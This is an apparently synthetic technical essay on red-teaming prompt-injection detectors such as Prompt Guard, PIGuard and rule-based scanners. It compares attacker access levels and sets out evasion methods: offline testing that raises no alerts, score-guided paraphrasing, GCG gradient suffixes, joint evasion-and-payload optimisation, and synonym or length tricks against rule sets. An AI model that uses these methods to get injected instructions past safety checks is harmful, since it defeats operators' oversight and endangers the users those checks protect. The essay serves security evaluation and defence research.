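# White-box attacks on prompt-injection detectors and the limits of black-box evaluation

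## Prompt-injection detectors and the levels of access an attacker can have

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM). Such software gives the model a single string containing both an instruction (summarise these reviews) and the data to work on (the reviews), and the model cannot reliably tell the two apart. Anyone who can write into the data can therefore try to insert an instruction. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) defines the attack similarly, as embedding a prompt in untrusted data so that the model performs a task the attacker chose instead of the intended one.

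Meta's model card (the public description that developers post alongside a model) for *Prompt-Guard-86M*, a detector released in 2024, includes a harmless example of prompt injection. A website contains a remark asking its reader to recommend a certain product over all others. A person would skip past it, but an AI assistant searching the web for a shopper may treat it as part of its instructions and promote the product. The remark is the payload, the instruction that the attacker wants the assistant to follow, and the assistant is the protected model.

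An application that uses a prompt-injection detector sends untrusted text to the detector first, blocks whatever it flags, and forwards the rest unchanged to the protected model. In *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), the detector takes one string at a time, keeps no record of earlier strings, and receives nothing back from the protected model.

### Kinds of detector

Small text classifiers need little enough compute to run on every input, which is much of their appeal. To build one, a developer takes an encoder, a pretrained network that turns text into numbers, and trains it further on examples labelled harmless or malicious. Meta's current detector, Prompt Guard 2, comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, both built on Microsoft's DeBERTa encoders. Anyone who accepts the licence can download the weights from the page with Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* model card.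 Each model takes at most 512 tokens (words or fragments of words) at once, so Meta advises developers to split longer texts into segments and scan each one.

Meta's 2024 Prompt Guard model had a separate label for embedded instructions such as product recommendations. Meta dropped that label from Prompt Guard 2 because it considered it too broad to be useful, and the newer models are meant to call a text malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. Whether the product remark counts as a missed injection for Prompt Guard 2 therefore depends on whose definition one uses, as does any evasion rate.

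The security company Protect AI offers another open classifier. According to its *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, the weights have a permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and the model covers injections in English but not jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its own safety rules. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, trained a third classifier on a DeBERTa encoder. It was later renamed PIGuard because of licensing issues, according to *PIGuard*, the page where the account leolee99 hosts its weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Li and Liu had complained that the developers of earlier open classifiers released weights but withheld training data or methods. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIGuard*, the peer-reviewed version of the work, also released code and datasets, so an attacker can study the classifier's training data as well as its weights.

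A general-purpose language model can also serve as a detector. The simplest method is to ask the model whether a text contains an injected instruction. Known-answer detection, which Jia and colleagues also describe, instead gives the model a small task with a known answer, such as repeating a string, and appends the suspect text. If the model doesn't return the string, something in the text has probably diverted it. A later design, DataSentinel, fine-tunes the model for this purpose with a game-theoretic method and depends on hiding the answer from attackers. Detectors of this kind can be "open" in several senses, because the underlying model may be public while the prompt around it stays secret.

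Other detectors use signals from inside a language model as it processes the text. Attention Tracker measures whether the model's attention (how heavily it draws on each part of its input) has shifted from the user's instruction to an injected one, and reduces this to a single "focus score". *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, describes related detectors that separate harmless from adversarial prompts by their hidden activations or by the gradients they produce. Such a detector may have few weights of its own, in which case the weights that matter to an attacker are mostly those of the underlying language model.

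Other detectors use hand-written rules, such as lists of suspicious phrases, patterns, and checks for odd characters. Shire and Kim include a rule-based detector only as a lower bound for comparison. A rule set has no trained weights, so anyone who has the source code has the entire detector.

Some vendors publish neither weights nor code. Lakera Guard and Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield are both closed commercial products, and Azure Prompt Shield returns only a label. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) tested six detectors from five developers and treated only Azure Prompt Shield as closed.

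### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors compute a score before they give a label. The score s(x) of a text x is usually a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the detector's confidence that x is malicious. In Meta's developer documentation for *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a two-word greeting scores 0.001 and a text that tells the model to discard its instructions scores 1.000. The application needs a yes-or-no answer, so someone picks a threshold, and the detector flags x when s(x) reaches it.

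Two kinds of error follow. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the detector flags. The evasion rate is the share of real injections that it labels clean, which statisticians call the false negative rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector scans 1,000 harmless texts and 100 injections:

| Threshold | Injections flagged | Injections labelled clean | Harmless texts flagged | Harmless texts labelled clean | Evasion rate | False positive rate |
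|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 40 | 960 | 5% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 80 | 20 | 5 | 995 | 20% | 0.5% |

Raising the threshold removes most of the false alarms but lets four times as many injections through. The better setting depends on the traffic. If one text in 10,000 carries an injection, the lower threshold produces roughly 400 false alarms for each injection that arrives, which few operators would tolerate for long.

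Developers often summarise a detector's performance with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of injections caught against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen injection scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that every injection scores higher than every harmless text.

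A detector can rank every injection above every harmless text and still label many texts wrongly, because its threshold may be in the wrong place. Jia and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.92 and a false positive rate of 89% for Meta's 2024 detector on the OpenPromptInjection benchmark. The detector mostly ranked injections above harmless texts, but nearly all the harmless texts also scored above the threshold. (Meta reports a false positive rate of 0.8% for the injection label on test data drawn from the same datasets as the training data.) Attention Tracker had the opposite problem on a second benchmark, where its AUC was 1.00 but it missed 69% of the injections.

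Detectors with similar AUCs can also perform very differently at the low false positive rates that a working system needs. On Meta's private benchmark of English jailbreaks, the first Prompt Guard has an AUC of 0.987 and the larger version 2 model has 0.998. But when each threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless texts, the first catches 21.2% of the attacks and the second catches 97.5%. If a detector scored 1.3% of harmless texts above every attack and the rest below every attack, its AUC would be exactly 0.987, but a threshold that limits false positives to 1% would catch no attacks.

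A detector's error rate depends on the test set. Protect AI reports 99.93% accuracy for its classifier on its evaluation set and 95.25% on 20,000 prompts from datasets not used in training. On that second set, the classifier caught 99.74% of the injections, but the published accuracy, precision and recall together imply that it flagged about 9% of the harmless prompts. Li and Liu attribute many such false positives to classifiers having learned to react to words common in attacks, such as "ignore", wherever they occur. On 339 harmless sentences that they seeded with such words, none of the four open classifiers they tested got more than 60% right, when random guessing would get 50%. The best threshold can also vary widely between training runs. Shire and Kim trained one DeBERTa detector five times with different random seeds, tuned the threshold each time on validation data, and got thresholds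 ranging from 0.01 to 0.904.

### Static tests and adaptive attacks

The evasion rate, unlike the false positive rate, also depends on which attacks someone chooses. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks written without reference to the detector being tested. An attacker designs or adjusts an adaptive attack to evade that particular detector.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that only tests with attacks adapted to the defence can support a claim of robustness, and they support this by breaking twelve published defences, some fully and the others substantially. Static test sets usually reuse prompts that worked on an earlier model. They think running a standard optimisation algorithm also helps little unless it is adjusted to the defence. They follow a security convention dating back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883 of assuming that the attacker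 knows how the system works and has ample computing power. Jia and colleagues ask only that people who propose a defence make their best effort to adapt existing attacks to it.

Static tests are easy to run and repeat, and they compare different detectors on the same inputs. Shire and Kim froze their test sets for this reason and placed adaptive attackers outside their scope. Meta argues in the 2024 card that a detector is worth having if it catches common, easily detected techniques, because less motivated attackers fall back on them. That seems right, but it applies only to attackers who do not try very hard.

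In its 2024 model card for Prompt Guard, Meta warned that because the model was openly released, attackers could use known adversarial methods to construct inputs that mislead the classifier itself. In the Prompt Guard 2 card, Meta still lists "Vulnerability to Adaptive Attacks" as the first limitation and warns that adversaries may develop attacks specifically to bypass detection, but it no longer mentions the open release in that warning. Meta also changed how the new models split text into tokens, to help them resist attacks that insert spaces or break up words. Neither card's performance tables include a result against an adaptive attacker.

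### Levels of access

Adaptiveness and access are separate. A researcher can run a static test on a detector whose weights are public, and an attacker who sees only labels can still adapt. Access determines which quantities the attacker can compute.

An attacker with no feedback plants text on a web page and never learns whether a detector flagged it. They can't compute anything about that detector, but they can practice on others and hope for transfer, meaning that an attack developed on one detector also works on another. This is the attacker in Shire and Kim's benchmark. Real attackers may have slightly more information, since a visible effect, such as a product appearing among the recommendations, shows that the text got through. The absence of an effect is harder to interpret, because the detector may have blocked the text or the protected model may have disregarded it.

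An attacker with label access can submit texts and see only "flagged" or "clean", which is one bit per query. With these labels, the attacker can estimate the evasion rate of a batch of attempts. If two nearly identical texts get different labels, the attacker can also locate part of the decision boundary, which separates the texts the detector flags from those it passes. Labels help little far from the boundary, because a hundred variants may all be flagged with no sign of which came closest to passing.

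With score access, the attacker can compare the scores of two flagged texts and keep the text with the lower score. They can also rank the words in a text by influence by removing each word in turn and recording how much the score changes. This takes about n + 1 queries for a text of n words, and the operator can log or limit those queries if they go through its system. Label and score access are both black-box access because the attacker submits text and sees only the resulting label or score.

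Logic access means knowing the rules, preprocessing, thresholds or prompts, but not the trained weights. The attacker can work out what text the classifier receives after cleaning and segmentation, and how low a score must be for the detector to label the text clean. If the detector consists only of rules, they can compute its verdict for any text on their own machine, but if it contains a trained classifier, they still have to query it to learn a score. Logic access is not strictly a higher level than score access, because an attacker can have either without the other and is better off with both.

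An attacker with white-box access has the detector's full weights and can run it on their own hardware. They can compute exact scores for as many texts as that hardware allows, with no operator watching. They can also inspect the detector's internal states, which are the intermediate numbers in each layer, and compute gradients. Gradients show, for every token at once, how fast and in which direction the score would change if the token's numerical representation changed slightly.

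Published weights do not always give an attacker white-box access to the deployed detector. Meta recommends fine-tuning its classifiers on data from the application, and an operator who does so ends up with different weights. An attacker with the public weights then has only a closely related model, and may also not know the threshold and segmentation the operator chose.

### Different meanings of "white-box"

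Researchers define black-box and white-box access differently. Nasr and colleagues call an attacker white-box only if the attacker has access to the architecture, parameters and internal states and can compute gradients. They divide black-box attackers into those who see scores and those who see only the final output. Hackett and colleagues call a target black-box if it only returns a label or blocks the request, and white-box if it also reveals confidence scores. Hong and colleagues add a third category, gray-box, between the two.

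| What the attacker has | Hackett and colleagues | Nasr and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label or final output only | Black-box | Black-box (generation only) | Black-box |
| Scores or log probabilities as well | White-box | Black-box (with logits) | Gray-box |
| Parameters and gradients | White-box | White-box | White-box |

The middle row causes the confusion. Hackett and colleagues reached all their detectors through an interface that returned the top label and, for the detectors they call white-box, a confidence value. Nasr and colleagues would class an attack that uses only those outputs as black-box with scores. The looser usage is understandable because an attacker could download the detectors that gave scores and compute gradients from them. But being able to compute gradients is different from using them. The stricter meaning is more useful because a detector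 that withstands attacks guided by scores may still fail against attacks guided by gradients, and a reader who sees only the word "white-box" cannot otherwise tell which of the two the researchers tried.

### Access to the protected model

An attacker's access to the protected model can differ from their access to the detector. Hackett and colleagues placed their detectors in front of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model whose weights are not public. An attacker facing such a system could have all of the detector's weights and none of the protected model's. The reverse is possible when a closed commercial detector guards an open-weight model. When a detector reads the protected model's activations, the two kinds of access are largely the same.

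In the general adaptive attack that Jia and colleagues propose, the attacker searches for a text that keeps two losses low at once. The evasion loss is low when the detector labels the text clean, and the task loss is low when the protected model is likely to produce the response the attacker wants. A constant α sets the balance between them. Gradients for the evasion loss come from the detector's weights, and gradients for the task loss come from the protected model's weights. An attacker who has only the detector's weights can therefore optimise the evasion loss but must find out by trial whether the payload still works.

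The evasion rate covers only the first of these hurdles. End-to-end success is the share of attempts that clear both:

end-to-end success = P(detector labels the text clean) × P(protected model carries out the payload, given that the text got through)

If 20% of attempts pass the detector and the protected model obeys half of those, end-to-end success is 10%. The evasion rate is therefore an upper limit on end-to-end success for any given set of attempts. The share of passing attempts that the model obeys cannot be measured separately and treated as a constant, because the changes that get a text past the detector may also garble the payload. Shire and Kim deliberately leave this share out because it depends on the protected model and the application, and they count an attack as successful once it passes the detector.

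## What an attacker gains from the detector's weights

An attacker with a detector's weights can test inputs privately, see exact scores, compute gradients, and reuse what they find wherever the same detector runs. Some of these advantages are much more dependable than others, and the attacker can't learn from any of them whether the protected model will carry out the payload.

### Trials that raise no alert

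An attacker who tests drafts on a live system pays for the failures. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, write the cost of attacking a classifier through its labels alone as

cost = (all queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × cost of a flag)

Each query costs the attacker little, but a flagged query can lose the attacker an account or get an address blocked. In tests of existing label-only attacks on an image classifier, the classifier flagged at least half the queries in every case. The attack that needed the fewest queries used a median of 328, and the classifier flagged 244 of them.

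Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks to avoid flags. This cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but one redesigned attack needed at least 350 times as many unflagged queries as before. According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), these stealthier attacks could make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) states that even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender.

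With a local copy of the detector, the attacker no longer faces this trade-off. They can test drafts on their own machine, where nobody else sees which ones are flagged, and each test uses only computing time. A small classifier needs little computation, so an attacker can run it on every draft just as an operator can run it on every input.

Suppose a detector misses each rewrite of a payload with probability 2%, independently of the others. An attacker on a live system, blocked after five alerts, gets a rewrite through with probability

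1 − 0.98^5 = 9.6%

An attacker who tests 50 rewrites offline finds at least one miss with probability

1 − 0.98^50 = 63.6%

and raises no alert, because they send only the rewrite that passed. With 228 rewrites the probability reaches 99%. The detector is equally accurate in both cases. The offline attacker does better because nobody stops them after five failures.

The example assumes that the local copy matches the deployed detector and that something in the application counts alerts. The detector itself may not count them, since the kind in Shire and Kim's model keeps no record from one text to the next. If nothing counts alerts, an attacker can make 50 attempts on the live system too. But if the operator keeps logs, about 49 of those attempts would appear in them, and the operator could use them to retrain the detector. The operator gets none of these attempts if the attacker tests offline.

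The assumption of independence matters more. Rewrites of one payload resemble each other, so a detector that catches one will often catch the rest. In every row of this table the detector misses 2% of rewrites on average, but the misses cluster differently:

| Which payloads the detector can miss | Success within five live attempts | A miss found in 50 offline rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| All of them, 2% of the time | 9.6% | 63.6% |
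| Half of them, 4% of the time | 9.2% | 43.5% |
| One in ten, 20% of the time | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| One in fifty, every time | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The more the misses cluster, the less an attacker gains from rewriting the same payload. In the last row, 50 rewrites are no better than one, and offline testing only lets the attacker learn privately that the payload won't get past the detector.

An attacker who can change the kind of text as well as the wording benefits when a detector's misses cluster in certain types of attack. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set a threshold at which the larger Prompt Guard 2 model flagged 1% of harmless standalone prompts, then used the same threshold for different types of attack. The detector missed 1% of jailbreaks, 22% of documents carrying instructions to insert scams or misinformation, and 69% of documents carrying instructions that changed the form of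 the output, for example by translating or encoding it. An attacker with a local copy could find a gap that wide with a few dozen test texts. They could also find it on a live system, but they would probably set off alerts.

### Exact scores

So far the attacker has used only the detector's labels, and each rewrite has been independent of the earlier ones. Scores let the attacker build on partial progress. Suppose, as a simplification, that a text passes only after six of its words are replaced, and that each word has ten possible replacements, exactly one of which is right. With labels alone, the attacker may have to try all 10^6 combinations, because every combination with fewer than six right replacements is flagged. If each right replacement lowers the score regardless of the other words, the attacker can settle one word at a time and needs at most 60 trials. The saving will usually be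 smaller with real detectors, because the effect of one word depends on the others.

Biswas tested a weak version of this search. A language model wrote four paraphrases of each of 91 injections, with instructions to keep the payload, and Biswas kept whichever paraphrase the detector scored lowest. The evasion rate rose from 59.3% to 98.9% for Prompt Guard 2 and from 64.8% to 86.8% for Protect AI's classifier. Both detectors were weak before the search, missing more than half the injections, but four paraphrases per injection were enough to evade them on most of the rest.

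Biswas calls this attack black-box, which is correct under the stricter definition because it uses only scores. The search attack that Nasr and colleagues ran against several detectors also relied on scores and labels. But both of Biswas's detectors are open, so an attacker can run them locally and get unlimited scores without the queries being logged. That may be much of the practical value of having the weights.

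A local copy also gives finer scores than most interfaces do. A classifier with two labels first computes a raw number z, called a logit, and then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector labels a text clean once z falls below 0, so an attacker who has lowered a text's z from 12 to 8 is a third of the way there. Through an interface that rounds scores to three decimal places, the attacker would see no change, because the score is 1.000 at both values.

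Exact scores also help an attacker who doesn't know the operator's threshold. The attacker can keep lowering the text's score until it would pass at any plausible threshold. This may take little effort, since the attacks that detectors missed in Biswas's main tests had average scores of roughly 0.001 to 0.007.

### Gradients over discrete text

An attacker who sees only the detector's scores has to try a change to find out whether it helped. With the weights, the attacker can also compute gradients, which help predict which changes are worth trying. Suppose an attacker can alter 20 tokens and the detector's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. There are about two million ways to swap a single token, and scoring them all would take two million runs of the detector. One gradient calculation, which takes about as much compute as a few runs, estimates the effect of every swap at once.

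These estimates are accurate for images because a pixel's brightness can change by a tiny amount, and over such a small change the score is almost linear. The attacker shifts every pixel slightly in the direction given by the gradient, recalculates the gradient, and repeats.

Text doesn't allow small steps. The gradient g covers only slight changes to a token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it), and there is no token slightly different from "ignore". The attacker has to replace the whole token with another one, whose embedding may be far away, and the gradient then supplies only an extrapolation:

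predicted change in score = g · (new embedding − old embedding)

An invented one-dimensional example shows how the gradient can mislead an attacker choosing a replacement token. Suppose the current token is at position e = 0 and the detector's score at position e is 0.6 − 0.2e + 0.15e². The slope at e = 0 is −0.2, so a small move to the right lowers the score. A step of 0.1 would lower it from 0.6 to about 0.58, almost exactly as the slope predicts. The score is lowest near e = 0.67, but the nearest available token is at e = 2. The linear estimate of the score there is 0.2, while the true score is 0.8.

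The usual algorithm for text, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist promising replacements. As Jia and colleagues describe it, GCG then builds a random batch of candidates that each contain one replacement from the shortlist, runs every candidate through the model, and keeps the one with the lowest true loss. Nasr and colleagues give a standard figure of 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to optimise a suffix (a string added at the end of a text) of 20 tokens. An attacker can run that many queries on their own hardware, but sending them to someone else's system would be conspicuous.

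Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable, because small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. They generally recommend methods that work on the text directly. Only white-box access provides gradients, but they are the attacker's least dependable tool, so a failed gradient attack is weak evidence that a detector is robust.

An attacker with gradients can find attacks that a search using only the classifier's scores misses. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) attacked an open-weight safety classifier that decides whether a model's reply is harmful. Like an injection detector, it is a trained classifier that gives a verdict on text. A search guided by the classifier's scores, choosing among a fixed set of harmless-looking wrappers, changed the verdict on 1 of 15 harmful replies. GCG, a gradient-based attack, changed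 it on 21 of 30, using a 20-token suffix and only 50 steps of 32 candidates. Neither attack altered the wording of the harmful text itself.

The difference can't all be credited to gradients, because the score-guided search could pick only from a short list of wrappers, while GCG could build any string of 20 tokens. To isolate the effect of gradients, Gao would have needed a third attack that searched the same strings as GCG using only scores. The result does show that a classifier can resist a score-guided attack but fail against an attacker who has its weights and a modest budget. GCG failed on nine replies, and the classifier was still at least 93% confident that each was harmful.

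### Reusing a finding

If a thousand applications run the same detector with the same settings, a text that gets past it in one application will get past it in all of them, so the attacker only has to search for such a text once. They can also send the finished text to an application they have never contacted before, so even an operator who watches for suspicious queries will have seen no earlier ones from them.

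A suffix fitted on one set of payloads can also work on others. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a detector that reads a language model's activations, gives each token a harm score, and averages the scores over the prompt. The researchers fitted a suffix on one set of harmful prompts, without using gradients, and then added it to prompts from a separate test set. The detector flagged every test prompt without the suffix and none with it. The attack success rate rose from 6.7% to 95.0%, the same as with no defence.

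The weakness was the averaging. If 20 tokens score 0.9 each and another 40 score 0.05 each, the average is 0.33, even though all the harmful tokens are still there. The same researchers found that a rule that gives most weight to the highest-scoring tokens flagged every prompt again at the same false positive rate. They argue that no appended suffix can defeat this rule, because the model processes text from left to right and later text cannot change the activations of earlier tokens. That reasoning seems sound for text added at the end, but it doesn't cover text placed before the harmful part or a rewording of the harmful part itself.

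Reuse therefore depends on the installations really being alike, and a change in how one combines scores can be enough to stop it, as can a move to a different kind of detector. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports a GCG suffix optimised against a detector that reads one layer of a small open model, Qwen3-4B. With thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate, the suffix cut the share of injections this detector caught from 100% to 48%, and the model still obeyed the payload. The same suffix barely affected a text classifier from Protect AI, whose detection rate fell from 62.5% to 60.0%. The test covered one suffix and one pair of very different detectors, so it is weak evidence of how well attacks transfer between similar detectors, such as two DeBERTa classifiers.

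### The joint objective

An attacker who only wants a low score has an easy job, because a two-word greeting already gets one. That is why Jia and colleagues balance evasion against the payload's success. For a text x with detector score s(x), threshold t and payload loss L(x), the attacker's problem is to

minimise s(x) + α · L(x), with s(x) < t

where α is the balancing constant. A common choice for the payload's loss is L(x) = −log P(target | x), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model produces a chosen target response. Both terms carry a plus sign because the attacker wants both to be small. (The published equation of Jia and colleagues has a minus sign in front of the evasion loss, but their text says that a lower evasion loss means better evasion, so the sign appears to be a misprint.) In their experiments they set α to 0.01.

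Without the payload term, the search tends to damage the instruction it is meant to deliver. Jia and colleagues saw this when they let the algorithm change the words of the injected instruction as well as the separator text before it. Evasion improved on one of their benchmarks because, they explain, the optimisation had replaced some of the instruction's tokens, so the text no longer seemed to contain a clear instruction.

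Biswas found that paraphrases selected for low scores against Prompt Guard 2 worked less often than the original injections. They succeeded against the protected model, a small open Qwen model, 15.4% of the time, compared with 38.5% for the originals. The originals passed the detector 59.3% of the time. If passing and working are independent, which is roughly what Biswas found on a larger set, about 23% of the originals would have done both, compared with 15.4% of the paraphrases. By that estimate, the search raised the evasion rate by 40 percentage points but made the attack as a whole less successful, which an attacker who measured only evasion would have missed.

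*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) notes that optimising only for the response the attacker wants, with no term for the detector, produces prompts that detectors readily catch, because the text is improbable as language and causes abnormal activations. The paper adds a separate evasion term, weighting evasion by λ and the attack by 1 − λ.

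The threshold condition is needed because minimising a weighted sum can select a text that the detector still flags. Take t = 0.5 and α = 0.1. One candidate has a score of 0.6 and a payload loss of 1, for a total of 0.70. Another has a score of 0.45 and a payload loss of 3, for a total of 0.75. The first has the lower total, but the detector flags it and it never reaches the protected model. The second gets through, but with a loss of 3 the model produces the target response only about 5% of the time, compared with 37% for a loss of 1. Once a text is safely under the threshold, lowering its score further doesn't help against that detector, so the attacker does better to improve the payload.

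Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had difficulty optimising evasion and the payload together because their DeBERTa detector and the agents' language models split text into tokens differently. Swapping one token for the detector might not correspond to any single swap for the agent. They therefore alternated between a step to improve evasion and a step to improve the payload. They could optimise the weighted sum of the two terms directly when the detector and the agent shared a tokenizer.

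The payload's loss is also only a proxy for the attacker's goal. Zhan and colleagues used the opening words of a call to the attacker's tool as the target response. Against an agent fine-tuned to resist injections, the outputs often began with those words, but the attack succeeded less often than this would suggest. With another method, the outputs seldom matched the target exactly, but the attack often worked because the agent opened with a close paraphrase. A low loss is therefore a reason to expect success, but the attacker still has to run the model to find out.

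An attacker with the weights can also raise the score of harmless text so that the detector blocks it. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, used the weights of Llama Guard 3, Meta's open safety classifier, to find insertions of about 30 characters that made it block over 97% of legitimate requests.

### Knowing the detector, the protected model, or both

What the attacker can test offline depends on which of the two they have.

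| | Protected model known | Protected model unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector known** | Can test evasion and payload offline | Can test evasion offline; must guess or try the payload live |
| **Detector unknown** | Can test the payload offline; must guess or try evasion live | Must guess or try both live |

An attacker who has the weights of both the detector and the protected model can develop a payload against both before sending anything. *PIShield* (2025), which proposes a detector based on a language model's internal states, assumes this attacker in its strongest tests. The attacker has the weights of the protected model, the model that supplies the internal states, and the small classifier that reads them. Even with all these weights, an attacker may not know the full input. The protected model sees the payload together with a system prompt and a user's request, and an attacker who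 plants text on a web page usually knows neither. A payload that works offline with one request may fail with another.

A developer who rents a closed commercial model may naturally choose a free, open detector to protect it. An attacker cannot run the closed model locally, but they can test payloads on an open substitute and hope that the results carry over. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) takes this approach. The attacker can also try payloads on the live system, using the detector's weights to run a local copy and sending only payloads that pass it. Payloads that then fail against the model still don't trigger the detector. This lowers the attacker's total under the cost formula of Debenedetti and colleagues, which counts flagged queries more heavily than unflagged ones.

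Suppose the protected model carries out an attacker's payloads 5% of the time, independently on each attempt. If an attacker with the weights sends only texts that pass the detector, 20 live attempts have a 1 − 0.95^20 = 64% chance of at least one success and set off no alerts. An attacker without the weights, facing the detector that misses 2% of rewrites, would succeed on one attempt in a thousand and set off an alert on 98% of attempts. The attacker with the weights still needs some way to see whether the payload worked, and the application may have other defences that detect the attack.

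When a closed detector protects an open model, the attacker can refine the payload on their own copy of the model, but testing whether it evades the detector requires live queries, each of which may raise an alert. They can practise on an open detector first, though it is uncertain whether the attack will transfer, as the Qwen3-4B suffix illustrates. The attacker in *TopicAttack* (2025) knows neither the deployed model nor its defences, and can only write text that tends to work on many systems. That attacker has no particular detector to adapt to, and so is much closer to the one that a static test represents.

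## What an attacker gains from the detector's logic without its weights

An attacker who can't get a detector's weights may still be able to read its source code, its documentation or a paper about it. That is enough to reproduce a purely rule-based detector, but the attacker still has to query a trained classifier for its scores.

### What code and documentation reveal

*Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv et al., 2026) describes a scanner in enough detail to show how much an attacker can learn from a detector's logic alone. The scanner checks "skills" for prompt injections and other weaknesses. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that an AI agent loads for a particular task. The scanner applies 41 pattern rules, traces how data moves through the code, and can have a language model review the instructions.

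An attacker who has the detector's rules can look up which phrase caused it to flag a text. With labels alone, they would have to find the phrase by removing pieces of the text one at a time. The attacker can also see what no rule covers. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cover a limited set of injection patterns.

Many detectors also normalise text, or clean it up, before applying the rules. This scanner converts equivalent forms of a character into one form and removes unnecessary characters. An attacker who knows this can avoid wasting attempts on disguises the scanner will undo.

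An attacker who knows the detector's length limits knows which text it never reads. The scanner's reviewing model takes at most 120,000 characters of instructions, and 34 of the 1,587 public skills that Gandhi and colleagues scanned were over the limit. The scanner skips the review for those skills and marks it incomplete. How much this helps an attacker depends on whether the operator rejects every skill with an incomplete review or installs any skill that has no findings against it.

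A published threshold tells an attacker with score access when to stop lowering the score.

The scanner discards a match if it looks like a negated instruction, a documented example of an attack, or a placeholder password. Without exceptions like these, a scanner would flag a lot of security documentation. But an attacker who knows the exceptions can try to make a real instruction look like one of them, and then has to find out whether the protected model still follows it.

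An attacker who has a judging model's prompt can see what the model counts as an injection. In this scanner, the model has to assign each problem to one of seven categories, explain which trust boundary the instruction crosses, and quote the evidence exactly. The scanner drops any report that lacks these. The attacker can also use the prompt to build a copy of the judge if the underlying model is publicly available. Gandhi and colleagues reached their main reviewing model, Kimi K3, through a hosted service. An attacker could send the same prompt to the same model and collect verdicts without alerting the scanner's operator. For this kind of detector, access to the logic allows much of the private testing that access to the weights allows, though it doesn't provide gradients.

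### Testing an attacker who has read the code

Gandhi and colleagues plan to release their scanner's code, rules and prompts once their paper is accepted, but they leave its robustness to evasion for future work. The scanner caught 95.9% of the harmful skills in a static test on a 556-case benchmark.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes prompt-shield, an open-source collection of detectors. It assumes a better-informed attacker who has the source code, the thresholds and the published test results. Munirathinam tested two of the detectors against attacks written with that knowledge.

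One detector compares a text with about 80 stored attack phrases, by a method that biologists use to find similar stretches in genetic sequences. Each exact word match adds 3 points, each listed synonym adds 2, and each mismatch or gap subtracts 1. A text that copies a five-word phrase exactly scores 15, one that replaces every word with a listed synonym scores 10, and one that uses only unlisted words scores 0. The synonym lists are public. When Munirathinam rewrote 20 attacks with synonyms that were not on the lists, the number detected fell from 19 to none.

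The other detector looks for abrupt changes of writing style within a text. It skips texts shorter than 100 tokens because they contain too little to measure. It caught all 20 attacks when each was a command of about 30 tokens inside about 250 tokens of harmless text. It caught none after Munirathinam removed the harmless text, because the commands alone were too short for the detector to analyse. In both experiments, an attacker could have prepared the texts without weights, gradients or queries to a live system.

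Munirathinam also ran the 20 short attacks through the full collection of 34 detectors, which includes a trained classifier. The collection blocked all 20, or 14 with the classifier switched off. Munirathinam treats this as partial support for combining different kinds of detector, but it is little evidence of how the collection would perform against an attacker who has read all the code. The attacks targeted only the style detector and still contained overt commands to override instructions. The synonym-based detector flagged 8 of them, even though the earlier experiment had shown how to avoid it. An attacker with the access assumed in the paper would have made both changes and checked the result against the published pattern rules.

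The classifier would then be the main obstacle, since it flagged all 20 texts and an attacker can't work out its verdicts from the rules. Even for these particular attacks, 20 is a small sample. If the true evasion rate were 14%, the collection would block all 20 about 5% of the time. Munirathinam plans a larger test that targets five layers of the collection in turn.

These experiments measured only detection, and unusual synonyms might make an instruction less effective.

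An attacker gains less from reading a detector's logic if the detector already misses ordinary attacks, and may not need the code at all. In a separate test, Munirathinam generated 50 business documents and put paraphrased injections in 30 of them. The style detector, used alone, missed all 30, although nobody had adapted the injections to evade it.

### Detectors that rely on a secret

Munirathinam's attacker knows the code but not what a particular installation has recorded. For example, prompt-shield tracks near misses from each source and lowers the threshold for a source that has too many. In one test, ten texts from the same source each scored 0.65, below the threshold of 0.7, and passed. The detector then blocked an eleventh text from that source with a score of 0.63, but passed a text from another source with the same score. Munirathinam considers techniques that use such hidden records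 strictly stronger than those that depend only on the released code. That may overstate their advantage here, because an attacker who prepares a text elsewhere and sends it once only has to stay below the published threshold.

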